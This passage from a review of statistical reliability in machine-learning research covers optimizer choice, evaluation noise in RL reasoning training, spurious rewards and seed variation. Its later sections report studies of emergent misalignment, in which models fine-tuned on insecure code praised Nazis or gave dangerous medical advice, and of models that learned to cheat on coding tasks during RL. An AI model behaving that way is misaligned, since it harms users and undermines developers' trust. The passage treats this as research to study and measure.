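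Zhao and colleagues conclude that developers can largely ignore the pretraining optimizer when choosing one for fine-tuning, but their scores for the longer runs don't support this. Fine-tuning with Muon instead of AdamW raised the score of the model pretrained with Muon by 2.9 points and lowered the other model's by 0.1. The 3.0-point difference between these effects is several times its standard error, but that error is estimated from the fine-tuning seeds, and the comparison covers only two pretrained models.

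The different measures may explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues fine-tuned on one narrow dataset at a time and measured losses, while Zhao and colleagues used varied instructions and counted correct answers. A model can forget more of its original text and still answer more questions correctly. But Zhao and colleagues also found that pretraining with Muon tended to reduce forgetting, which contradicts Li and colleagues more directly. Li and colleagues have much stronger evidence about the optimizers as methods, because they trained many models and searched widely for good settings. Zhao and colleagues' larger models and broader training data are closer to normal practice. Neither result justifies a general rule until someone repeats the pretraining at the larger size.

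Shared settings produced another misleading result in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. When they continued training on the original kind of text with one learning rate for all models, staying with the same optimizer seemed to help. The advantage disappeared after they tuned the learning rate for each combination of optimizers.

### Tuned baselines in older networks and in physics

Researchers had found the same problem in network architectures years earlier. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) compared the LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s, with two newer designs, the Recurrent Highway Network and NAS, which was found by automated search. They gave each design the same number of parameters and automatically tuned the learning rate, weight decay and several kinds of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network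 during training. The table shows perplexity (lower is better) for networks with 24 to 28 million parameters on two collections of text.

| Network | Earlier published result, Penn Treebank | After tuning, Penn Treebank | After tuning, Wikitext-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

Tuning moved the LSTM from last place to first. Its score on Penn Treebank improved by 10.7 points, compared with 3.2 and 4.3 for the newer networks. Melis and colleagues think the Recurrent Highway Network gained less because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, which is hard to avoid when developing a new design. Part of the LSTM's gain may come from other improvements to the network, since the earlier results used different code.

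They also checked whether the tuner had found lucky runs. Retraining the best settings with new seeds gave validation results about one standard deviation worse, so luck had contributed little. Allowing for all sources of noise, they treated a difference of 1.0 points as reliable. The LSTM's lead of 1.4 points over NAS on Penn Treebank is slightly above that threshold. On a third, character-level dataset, the LSTM and the Recurrent Highway Network were practically tied.

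Settings tuned on Penn Treebank worked badly on Wikitext-2. A one-layer LSTM had a perplexity of 76.3 on Wikitext-2 with the Penn Treebank settings and 65.9 after tuning on Wikitext-2. Earlier papers had commonly reused settings across datasets. The tuner needed about 1,500 trials for one typical network, while a grid search with five values for each of the network's six main hyperparameters would have required 5⁶ = 15,625.

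A recent case from physics involves neural operators, networks that learn to imitate simulations, for example of fluids or exploding stars. The Well, a 15-terabyte collection of simulations, came with results for several networks, each trained for at most 12 hours with little or no tuning. Its creators described these results as examples, but later papers treated them as baselines to beat. In *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026) tuned one of the networks, a Fourier neural operator, under the same 12-hour limit per run. They tried at most a few dozen settings per dataset and gave the network only the latest state of each simulation, although the original versions could use up to four earlier states.

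The tuned network had a lower error than both published neural operators on 15 of the 17 tasks. The error fell by a factor of 22 on a simulation of waves in a maze and by a factor of 27 on a simulation of a planet's atmosphere, but it hardly changed on several three-dimensional astrophysics tasks. Seven runs were still improving when the 12 hours of training ended, and on one dataset, training for 36 hours reduced the error by a further factor of 4.7.

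Pincha and colleagues used a single seed, which is enough to establish a 20-fold improvement but not the smallest ones. They don't claim that Fourier neural operators are better than other networks, because they tuned only the operators. On the maze task, one of the published convolutional networks still had a lower error than the tuned operator, despite having received little or no tuning.

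## Reinforcement learning for reasoning: gains smaller than the noise

Developers can improve a language model's reasoning by training it on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model gets a reward only when its answer passes this check, so nobody has to judge the answers or train a reward model.

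Researchers have since proposed many changes to the procedure, often citing gains of a few points on mathematics tests as evidence. Some of these tests have only 30 questions, and the same model's score can differ between two runs by more than the gain.

### How GRPO works

The usual training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO. PPO trains a second network to predict future reward and compares each result with the prediction. GRPO needs no second network, because it compares several answers to the same problem. One round of training works as follows:

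1. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, for example eight.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise.
3. The algorithm calculates how much better each answer is than the rest of its group:

   advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

4. The optimizer makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It uses PPO's clipped objective, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

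If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are correct, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73, so a correct answer gets more weight when correct answers are rare. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

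Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right result is therefore rewarded as much as a sound solution.

### The noise in a 30-question test

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a popular test of these models. Each year's two papers contain 30 questions in total. If a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, its score from one pass through the test has a standard error of

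√(0.3 × 0.7 / 30) = 0.084

or about 8 points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of 12 points, so without pairing the questions, a gap would have to reach about 23 points to be significant at the 5% level.

Repeating the exam reduces only the noise from sampling the model's answers, not the noise from the choice of questions. For example, one small model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs on the same questions. The formula gives a total standard error of 8.3 points, so the choice of questions contributes

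√(8.3² − 4.8²) = 6.7 points

Averaging ten runs cuts the sampling noise from 4.8 points to 1.5 but doesn't reduce the 6.7 points of noise from the choice of questions. Comparing two models on the same questions cancels part of that 6.7.

All of this is evaluation noise. Training adds more noise, which repeated evaluations of the same trained model cannot measure. Henderson's and Agarwal's teams had already shown that researchers working on simulated robots and Atari games can draw wrong conclusions from a few training runs.

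### Nine models tested 20 times

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured evaluation noise for nine released models with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Each model was run with 20 random seeds on AIME 2024, the 40-question AMC 2023 and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The seeds changed only how answers were sampled, not the models' weights.

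The paper describes the standard deviations as ranging from 5 to 15 points, with the largest on the two small tests. The upper end can't be a standard deviation, because the standard deviation of a score on 30 independent questions is at most 9.1 points, which happens when every answer has a 50% chance of being right. The 15 points make sense as the gap between the best and worst of 20 runs, which would correspond to a standard deviation of about 4. In the paper's later results, most standard deviations on AIME are between 3 and 6 points.

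Sampling settings also changed the scores. Temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely token, changed average accuracy by up to 15 points. Top-p, which restricts the choice to the most likely tokens, changed accuracy by up to 8 points. Two papers that test the same model with different settings can therefore report very different baselines. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best settings for each model and averaging at least ten runs on small tests.

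They also ran the same models on five computer clusters. On AIME 2024, the scores differed by up to 8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. If each cluster's score is the average of ten runs, and single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest scores from five identical clusters would typically differ by about 4.4 points from noise alone. The 8-point difference therefore suggests a real effect of hardware or software, while the 6-point difference could be mostly noise.

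### Which gains survived

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under standard conditions. In the main group were models that several teams had made by training R1-Distill 1.5B further with reinforcement learning. R1-Distill 1.5B is a small model that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its much larger reasoning model, R1.

The table shows each model's gain over R1-Distill, in points. The margins are standard errors calculated from the published means and standard deviations over ten runs. They account only for variation from sampling answers.

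| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 ± 2.4 | −1.0 ± 2.1 | +3.5 ± 1.6 |
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 ± 2.9 | +0.4 ± 2.4 | +1.5 ± 2.2 |
| Open-RS3 | +1.0 ± 2.1 | +2.4 ± 2.6 | −2.3 ± 2.1 |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 ± 2.3 | +1.7 ± 2.6 | +1.0 ± 2.1 |
| II-Thought | +3.3 ± 2.4 | +1.7 ± 2.1 | +8.0 ± 2.0 |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 ± 2.0 | +4.7 ± 2.0 | +7.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 ± 2.6 | +8.0 ± 2.1 | +4.7 ± 1.9 |

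The gains of 10% to 15% that the Open-RS team had reported almost disappeared. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR achieved robust, significant improvements. Based on the standard errors in the table, there is a good case that FastCuRL did too. Its gain on AIME 2025 is more than twice its standard error, and it scored 3.3 points below DeepScaleR on that test, a difference that could be due to chance (its standard error is 1.8).

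One of their arguments against the other models is too strict. They note that the new models' scores on AIME 2024 fall within the range of R1-Distill's individual runs. But an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run, so a new model's average can fall within that range and still reflect a real improvement.

They also take the lower scores on AIME 2025 as a sign that reinforcement learning overfits to older tests. DeepScaleR scored 6.7 points lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, but R1-Distill, which didn't have the extra training, scored 6.4 points lower. The newer exam may be harder for these models. STILL-3 is a better example of possible overfitting, since its gain shrank from 6.0 points on the 2024 exam to 1.7 on the 2025 exam.

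Each row of the table describes one trained model. There is good evidence that DeepScaleR is better than the model it started from, but the comparison includes no repeated training runs, so it doesn't show how reliably the method produces such a model.

### Is supervised fine-tuning better?

Hochlehnert and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that supervised fine-tuning generalizes better than reinforcement learning. They base this on released models, whose developers chose different starting models and training data. Most of the reinforcement-learning models in their main comparison have 1.5 billion parameters, while those in the supervised group have 7 billion. Several supervised models also learned from the written reasoning of R1, a far stronger model, whereas a model trained with GRPO learns from its own attempts.

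Even within the supervised group, the data seem to matter more than the training method. OpenThinker and OpenThinker2 were both trained from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, but they scored 30.5% and 53.0% on AIME 2024, a larger difference than any reinforcement-learning method in the table above produced. However, OpenThinker2 scored 6.7 points lower than its predecessor on MATH-500, which suggests that supervised training can overfit too. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that its developers selected data to suit certain tests.

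The classification of models by training method is also uncertain. The paper puts Eurus2 Prime in the supervised group but cites the work behind that model as research on reward design for reinforcement learning.

The results show that learning from a strong teacher's answers can work very well for a small model. To compare the training methods, a team would need to apply both to the same starting model, with the same problems and similar amounts of computing, and repeat each training run several times. Even then, the teacher's answers would give supervised training information that reinforcement learning lacks.

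### Thirteen data rules under one recipe

*DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares rules for choosing training data under controlled conditions, which comparisons of released models can't provide. The model learns nothing from GRPO on problems it always or never solves, so concentrating on more useful problems might speed up training.

They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no instruction tuning, in 13 configurations with 12 matched seeds each, for 156 runs. Every run used GRPO for 300 steps, with five answers per problem and the same 15,000 problems from mathematics, logic and science. They tested each model on 12 benchmarks and averaged the results, giving the three subjects equal weight. To remove the noise from sampling answers, they always used the model's most likely next token.

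Ordinary GRPO, which treats all the data equally, raised the average score from 42.01 to 49.77, a gain of 7.76 points (95% interval 7.28 to 8.25). The table shows how much eight rules for selecting or reweighting answers changed that result.

| Rule | What it does | Difference from ordinary GRPO | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| difffilter | Keeps problems with a success rate between 20% and 80% | +0.08 | −0.67 to 0.82 |
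| maxvar | Keeps about half of each group, with rewards as varied as possible | −0.58 | −1.39 to 0.23 |
| gfpo | Keeps the three answers with the most reward per token | −0.90 | −1.87 to 0.08 |
| topk | Keeps the half of all answers with the largest advantages, ignoring sign | −0.38 | −1.14 to 0.38 |
| ar | Gives less weight to unlikely tokens | −0.28 | −1.15 to 0.60 |
| per | Gives more weight to large advantages | −0.86 | −3.28 to 1.57 |
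| softmax | Does the same with an exponential formula | −0.23 | −1.44 to 0.98 |
| diffband | Gives double weight to answers with middling rewards | −0.02 | −0.61 to 0.57 |

Every interval includes zero. Topk was the best selection rule on the first three seeds, but on all 12 it did worse than ordinary GRPO. A paper that stopped at three seeds could have presented topk as an improvement.

Three more rules changed the proportions of mathematics, logic and science during training. Models trained with these rules scored 0.16 to 0.61 points higher than a control with fixed, equal proportions, but again every interval for the difference included zero.

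That control scored 49.00, while ordinary GRPO in the other comparison scored 49.77, although both used equal proportions and no special rule. This 0.77-point gap between two nominally identical methods is larger than any gain from changing the proportions. If the two sets of runs are independent, the gap is about 2.5 times its standard error, so a small, unrecorded difference between the experiments may have contributed. Liang and colleagues sensibly compare each rule only with the control from its own experiment.

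The team repeated the comparison on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. GRPO raised its score by 10.25 points, but no data rule clearly outperformed the others. An earlier version of this test gave much lower scores because the evaluation program silently scored some mathematics tasks as zero. An error like this affects every method's score, and running more seeds does not remove it.

### Why the data rules may still differ

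Two methods can differ even when the interval for their difference includes zero. The interval for difffilter, for example, runs from a loss of 0.67 points to a gain of 0.82. To show that a rule makes no practical difference, a team has to decide how small a difference is negligible, then find an interval that lies entirely within that margin. None of the eight intervals lies entirely within half a point of zero. With a margin of one point, the intervals for difffilter and diffband would be narrow enough.

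The intervals do rule out large gains for seven of the eight rules. The upper limit for each is below one point, far less than the 7.76 points from GRPO itself. The exception is per, whose runs varied much more than the others'.

Detecting smaller gains would take many more runs. For difffilter, the interval implies that the paired differences have a standard deviation of about 1.17 points. For matched pairs, the number of seeds needed for 80% power is

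n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.17 / 0.5)² ≈ 43

if the true gain is half a point.

Matching seeds reduces the noise only if the two methods' scores are positively correlated. The published intervals imply that the correlation with ordinary GRPO is about +0.5 for diffband but −0.6 for ar. The average over the eight rules is close to zero, so matching did little to reduce the noise in this experiment. A likely reason is that the models soon write different answers and from then on train on different data.

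The comparison also used only one standard version of each rule. A different strength, a longer run or a new learning rate might have helped some of them. Liang and colleagues state these limits and do not claim that the methods are equivalent. A rule can also have benefits that accuracy doesn't measure. In a separate analysis, gfpo matched ordinary GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks and produced answers about 5% shorter.

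### When another set of benchmarks picks another winner

In another experiment, Liang and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B in nine configurations, with three seeds for each. They averaged the same test results in two ways. Topk and diffband came first on the average of five mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, but gfpo and difffilter came first on the average of all 12 benchmarks, which gave equal weight to mathematics, logic and science.

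The correlation between the two rankings was −0.33. With nine configurations, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 40% of the time. The mathematics-heavy ranking did not predict the overall one, but the correlation is too weak to show that methods that help with mathematics tend to harm logic.

Liang and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the missing logic tests. They point to diffband, which had the highest average in logic and the lowest in science. Noise could also explain the disagreement. If the methods are almost equal, their ranking over three seeds will be largely due to chance and may differ between subjects.

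Two other ways of averaging all 12 benchmarks each had a correlation of 0.88 with the balanced average. Some of that agreement is expected, because all three averages combine the same scores from the same runs. The correlations show that the weighting mattered less than leaving out a subject. A team can avoid choosing a favourable summary by deciding on the benchmarks and their weights before it sees the results.

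### One attempt or 256

The number of attempts per question can also change which model scores higher. Researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model whose answers use many different approaches may do well at pass@256 even if its typical answer is no better than another model's.

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (Cao, Wen and Chen, 2026) introduces Cue-GRPO, a method for preserving that variety. Ordinary GRPO gives every correct answer to a problem the same advantage, so an approach that appears ten times gets ten times as much total credit as one that appears once. Cue-GRPO groups the correct answers by signs of their approach, such as "substitute" or "Case 1", and shifts credit towards the smaller groups.

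They trained both methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical version of Qwen, with three seeds. The table gives the percentage of 90 AIME questions solved.

| Seed | GRPO, pass@1 | Cue-GRPO, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@64 | Cue-GRPO, pass@64 | GRPO, pass@256 | Cue-GRPO, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 35.7 | 36.8 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| 42 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 36.9 | 39.0 | 47.8 | 52.2 |
| 123 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 35.8 | 35.7 | 44.4 | 46.7 |

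With one attempt, GRPO does better on two seeds and Cue-GRPO on one, and the averages are almost the same (8.2 and 8.4). With 256 attempts, Cue-GRPO does better on all three seeds. The paper's main results use seed 42, which happens to favour Cue-GRPO most at every number of attempts in the table.

The leads at pass@256 amount to three, four and two questions. A paired t-test on them gives p = 0.035, but it estimates the variation from only three numbers. A test that counts only which method scored higher can't give a p-value below 0.25 with three pairs.

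Pass@256 is also sensitive to rare successes. With seed 42, eight questions were solved only by Cue-GRPO and four only by GRPO. On these 12 questions, the model that solved each one gave an average of only 1.5 correct answers, 18 in total. Sampling another 256 answers per question could easily change which questions count as solved.

Cao and colleagues trained ordinary GRPO twice with seed 42, once for the main experiment and once for the ablations. Its pass@128 was 41.7 in the first run and 37.8 in the second. This 3.9-point difference is larger than Cue-GRPO's 3.0-point lead at pass@128 in the main experiment. Using the same seed evidently did not fix everything that affected the score.

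The same problem weakens the evidence about the grouping. In the ablation, a version that put answers into random groups reached 40.0 at pass@128, while Cue-GRPO reached 43.3. The random version did better than the second GRPO run but worse than the first. A single run of each version can't show how much the meaningful groups contribute.

Cue-GRPO also scored higher than GRPO at pass@256 in a single run on Llama, 35.6 to 32.2. Together with the three Qwen seeds, this makes it plausible that Cue-GRPO helps when many answers are sampled. For a user who samples only one answer, the results give no reason to prefer it.

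### Random rewards that raise the score

All these comparisons depend on the starting model. A training method can appear to work because it suits one model, and much of the research on RLVR used models from the Qwen family.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that should have been useless. In one version, each answer had a 50% chance of a reward, whether or not it was correct. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding selected wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

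On Llama and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, these meaningless rewards usually helped little or made results worse. Shao and colleagues also tested two published methods, one that rewards agreement with the model's most common answer and another that trains on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen but, with few exceptions, did not improve the other model families.

A team that tested only Qwen2.5-Math-7B could have made up an explanation for why its reward worked and supported it with a gain of more than 20 points. Testing a random reward on the same model, or the proposed reward on another model family, would have exposed the mistake. More seeds would not have helped, because every run would still have started from the same model.

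### Competing explanations

Shao and colleagues attribute part of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers, although it could not run the code. Before training with random rewards, 65% of its answers contained code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After the training, more than 90% of its answers contained code.

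Asking the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. But the switch to code can't easily explain the full gain from random rewards. If every answer had used code, and answers with code had kept their original accuracy of 60.9%, the score would have risen by only 11.5 points. Some other change must also have helped, such as the drop in repetition that Shao and colleagues observed.

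A random reward doesn't favour code, so the researchers looked for the cause of the gain in GRPO's clipping. With a clipping range of 20%, the objective rewards raising a token's probability from 50% to as much as 60%, but from 1% to only 1.2%. They argue that this difference strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. When they removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, and results varied widely between seeds.

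Chen and colleagues dispute this. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a useful learning signal, although it makes the model's answers less varied. They also report gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ, another reasoning model. They argue that a strong model produces few wrong answers that a random reward could reinforce by accident, so the training does less damage and is more likely to help.

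Another possibility is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer test, neither model did so for any problem. This is strong evidence that Qwen was trained on MATH-500 problems.

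Wu and colleagues then created new arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy on them, while random rewards gave no reliable gain. They conclude that memorization, not mathematical ability, explains the earlier results. The experiment supports this for MATH-500, but long arithmetic expressions also differ from competition problems in other ways, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other.

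Part of the apparent gain may also come from a badly measured starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better without the official chat template, the standard text placed around a question. Training seemed mostly to recover the accuracy lost by using the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the team behind the random-reward study, found that an irrelevant prompt could raise the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat its starting model prompted with a few worked examples.

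The newest explanation concerns what the starting model is ready to learn. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when training had moved on to more selective data. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of answers.

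| Source of the answers | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from both sets of answers. The answers and rewards were the same for both versions, so the difference must come from the models themselves. Chen and colleagues' account depends on the quality of the answers, so it can't explain this difference by itself. Memorized test questions can't explain all such gains either, because the test used newly generated problems.

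The runs behind these averages had very uneven results. In the second row, the 16 runs gained about 72 points in total, but the best run accounted for 66.5 of them, so the other 15 gained about 0.4 points each on average. The last row is better evidence because its average gain would still be about 12 points without its best run.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. A prompt that merely suggests the right kind of task can apparently get some models to use skills they already have.

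These explanations can all be partly true, because the experiments used different models, prompts and clipping settings. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward programs, treats the question as open.

Researchers can guard against the problem without knowing its cause. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a meaningless reward as a control. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, that control accounts for 21.4 of the 29.1 points gained, so the estimated benefit of rewarding correct answers is 7.7 points.

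## Safety findings: what one fine-tuned or pretrained model can show

Like the experiments with random rewards, much research on the safety of language models starts from a few released models. Researchers often fine-tune or test one released model, find that it is biased or easy to misuse, and attribute the result to how developers train such models.

### One copy of BERT or BERT in general

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes findings about an "artifact", meaning one released model, from findings about the "procedure", or method, that produced it. Thousands of papers had studied the language model BERT, most of them using the same few sets of weights. The papers' conclusions might hold for BERT's design and training data, or only for those weights.

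The team pretrained BERT 25 times, changing only the initial weights and the order of the training text. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, and the team released all 25 models so that others would not have to repeat the pretraining. On most tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the new models, but it beat all 25 at recognizing duplicate questions and did worse than all of them at reading comprehension.

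If the original were another run of the same method, it would have a 1 in 26 chance of beating all 25 new models on a given task. Across the roughly ten tasks tested, one such result is unsurprising. Differences in training may also have contributed, because the new models were trained on longer passages. Either way, anyone who studied only the original would have seen unusual results for BERT on those two tasks.

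A bootstrap over test items can't reveal this, so Sellam and colleagues propose the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples models as well as items:

1. Draw 25 models at random from the 25, putting each one back after drawing it.
2. Draw test items in the same way, until the new test set is as large as the old one.
3. Average the scores of the drawn models on the drawn items.
4. Repeat this many times. The spread of the averages gives an interval for the method's expected score.

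The uncertainty it measures is roughly

squared standard error = variance between models / number of models + variance between items / number of items

A larger test set shrinks only the second term. With a single model, step 1 draws the same model every time, so the procedure becomes the ordinary bootstrap. With n models, resampling gives an estimate of the first term that averages (n − 1)/n of the true value, which is 4% too low with 25 models and 50% too low with two.

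The procedure also handles comparisons. If researchers can apply a change to each existing model, such as extra training meant to reduce gender bias, they keep each model's original and changed versions together in every resample. If the change requires new pretraining, they resample the original and changed models separately. Comparing the 25 BERTs with one copy of another model treats that copy as fixed, so the conclusion applies to BERT as a method but only to that one copy of the other model.

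Safety measurements can vary far more than the accuracy that developers usually monitor. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with six seeds. The error rate on recordings like those used in training differed by at most 0.04 points, but the rate for Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, varied by 4.68 points. The usual 95% interval, computed by resampling recordings for one trained model, was 1.76 points wide.

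Those two widths understate the difference. Six draws from a normal distribution span about 2.5 standard deviations on average, while a 95% interval spans 3.9, so the standard deviation from training was about four times that from the choice of recordings. A developer who checked only familiar recordings would not have known that a seed was bad. The seed mattered much less on most measures when the team trained on about twice as much data, and more varied data.

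### Emergent misalignment in twelve open models

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes this "emergent misalignment" as narrow misbehaviour learned in training that generalizes to worse misbehaviour elsewhere.

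One clear case is enough to show that narrow fine-tuning can have broad effects, but not how often they occur or which models are susceptible.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment and extended it to 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. Any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, so they trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. They had each version complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. Another language model graded the completions from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). The effect of insecure code is the secure version's average grade minus the insecure version's.

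The original finding replicated. GPT-4o averaged 90.4% of the maximum grade after training on secure code and 77.0% after training on insecure code. On the eight questions from the 2025 study, the averages were 95.7% and 84.1%.

Results for the open models were more mixed. The table shows the effect for the five models where it was significant with at least one seed, and for one other model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The number in a model's name is usually its parameter count in billions. Both DeepSeek models have 671 billion parameters.

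| Model | Effect, first seed | p | Effect, second seed | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 | < 0.001 | +4.42 | < 0.001 |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 | < 0.001 | +1.21 | < 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 | 0.051 | +2.06 | < 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 | 0.205 | +2.29 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 | 0.192 | +1.00 | < 0.001 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 | 0.057 | −0.37 | 0.038 |

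Two models showed the effect with both seeds, and three showed it with only one. The other seven never showed it, although one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, has a result for only one seed. The paper's text excludes that model and so gives the number as six.

For Llama-3.1-70B, the first seed gave an effect of 0.99 (p = 0.051) and the second gave 2.06, so a team that used only one seed could have reported either no significant effect or a strong one. The first result implies a standard error of about 0.51. If the second measurement was about as precise, the gap of 1.07 between the seeds has a standard error of 0.72, so evaluation noise alone could explain it. The average effect, 1.53, is more than four standard errors above zero. The results therefore fit a real effect in both runs, one of which narrowly missed the significance threshold.

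Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gives better evidence of training noise, although Schreiber and Goldstein classify it as showing no effect. Its two results point in opposite directions and differ by 0.70, nearly three times the standard error of that difference. Evaluation noise alone would produce a gap this large, relative to its standard error, in at least one of 11 models about 5% of the time. A team that used only one seed could have reported that training on insecure code made this model slightly better behaved.

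### What two seeds leave open

Two significant results show that two particular insecure versions behave worse than their secure counterparts, but they give little information about how often another run would produce the same result. If half of all runs produced the effect, both of two runs would show it 25% of the time, and neither would 25% of the time.

Clean results are especially weak evidence. If n runs all show no problem, the highest failure rate that is still compatible with them at 95% confidence is

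1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If two models are trained with the same method and neither shows a safety problem, the method could still produce that problem in up to 78% of runs, at 95% confidence. With ten clean runs, the upper bound is 26%, and getting it below 5% takes 59. These figures assume that the test always detects the problem when it is there.

The counts alone don't even establish that some models are more susceptible than others. Across the 11 models with two seeds, seven of the 22 runs showed a significant harmful effect. If those seven had been distributed at random, there would be a 23% chance that at least two models showed the effect with both seeds. The sizes of the effects are more convincing. DeepSeek-V3.1's grades fell by three to four and a half points on a ten-point scale, while several smaller models hardly changed with either seed.

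Schreiber and Goldstein also report that the effect grows with model size, with a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models including GPT-4o. They acknowledge that a few large models or differences between model families could explain the correlation. Tuning is another possible explanation, because they set each model's learning rate by a rule of thumb. When they trained GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate, the effect shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. If the rule set the rate too high for larger models, they would look more susceptible even if size made no difference. The correlation was stronger, at 0.90, when the models were trained on reckless medical advice, but changing the dataset doesn't rule out this confound.

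They propose stopping the fine-tuning early as a remedy, because most affected models had nearly finished learning to write insecure code before the wider misbehaviour appeared. But the safe stopping point depended on the seed. For Qwen3-235B, the last saved version without a significant effect came at step 24 of 40 with one seed and at step 12 with the other, so a developer who relied on the first run would have stopped the second too late. Their rule also treats a non-significant difference as safe and picks the latest saved version that passes, so chance will sometimes make a version look safe when it isn't. A developer who stops early still has to test the resulting model.

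Misalignment can go undetected in every seed if the test questions don't elicit it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations, with at least three seeds per mixture. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the answers to the standard questions were misaligned. With a standing instruction to format answers like code, 25.0% were misaligned. The seven models that seemed unaffected in Schreiber and Goldstein's test might also misbehave on prompts that resemble their training data.

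Results for reinforcement learning are similarly mixed. Anthropic had reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during this training became misaligned more broadly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce this with open models and tools. The models consistently learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment appeared in only some of the tests. The reproduction differed from the original in its models, training tasks and algorithms, so it can't show which difference mattered.

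### Which prompts a model fails on

None of these experiments repeated the pretraining. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two pretraining runs on the same data lead to the same weaknesses. They used DataDecide, a public collection of pretrained (base) models that covers 25 data recipes, with three pretraining seeds for each. The recipes differ in their text sources, filters and mixtures.

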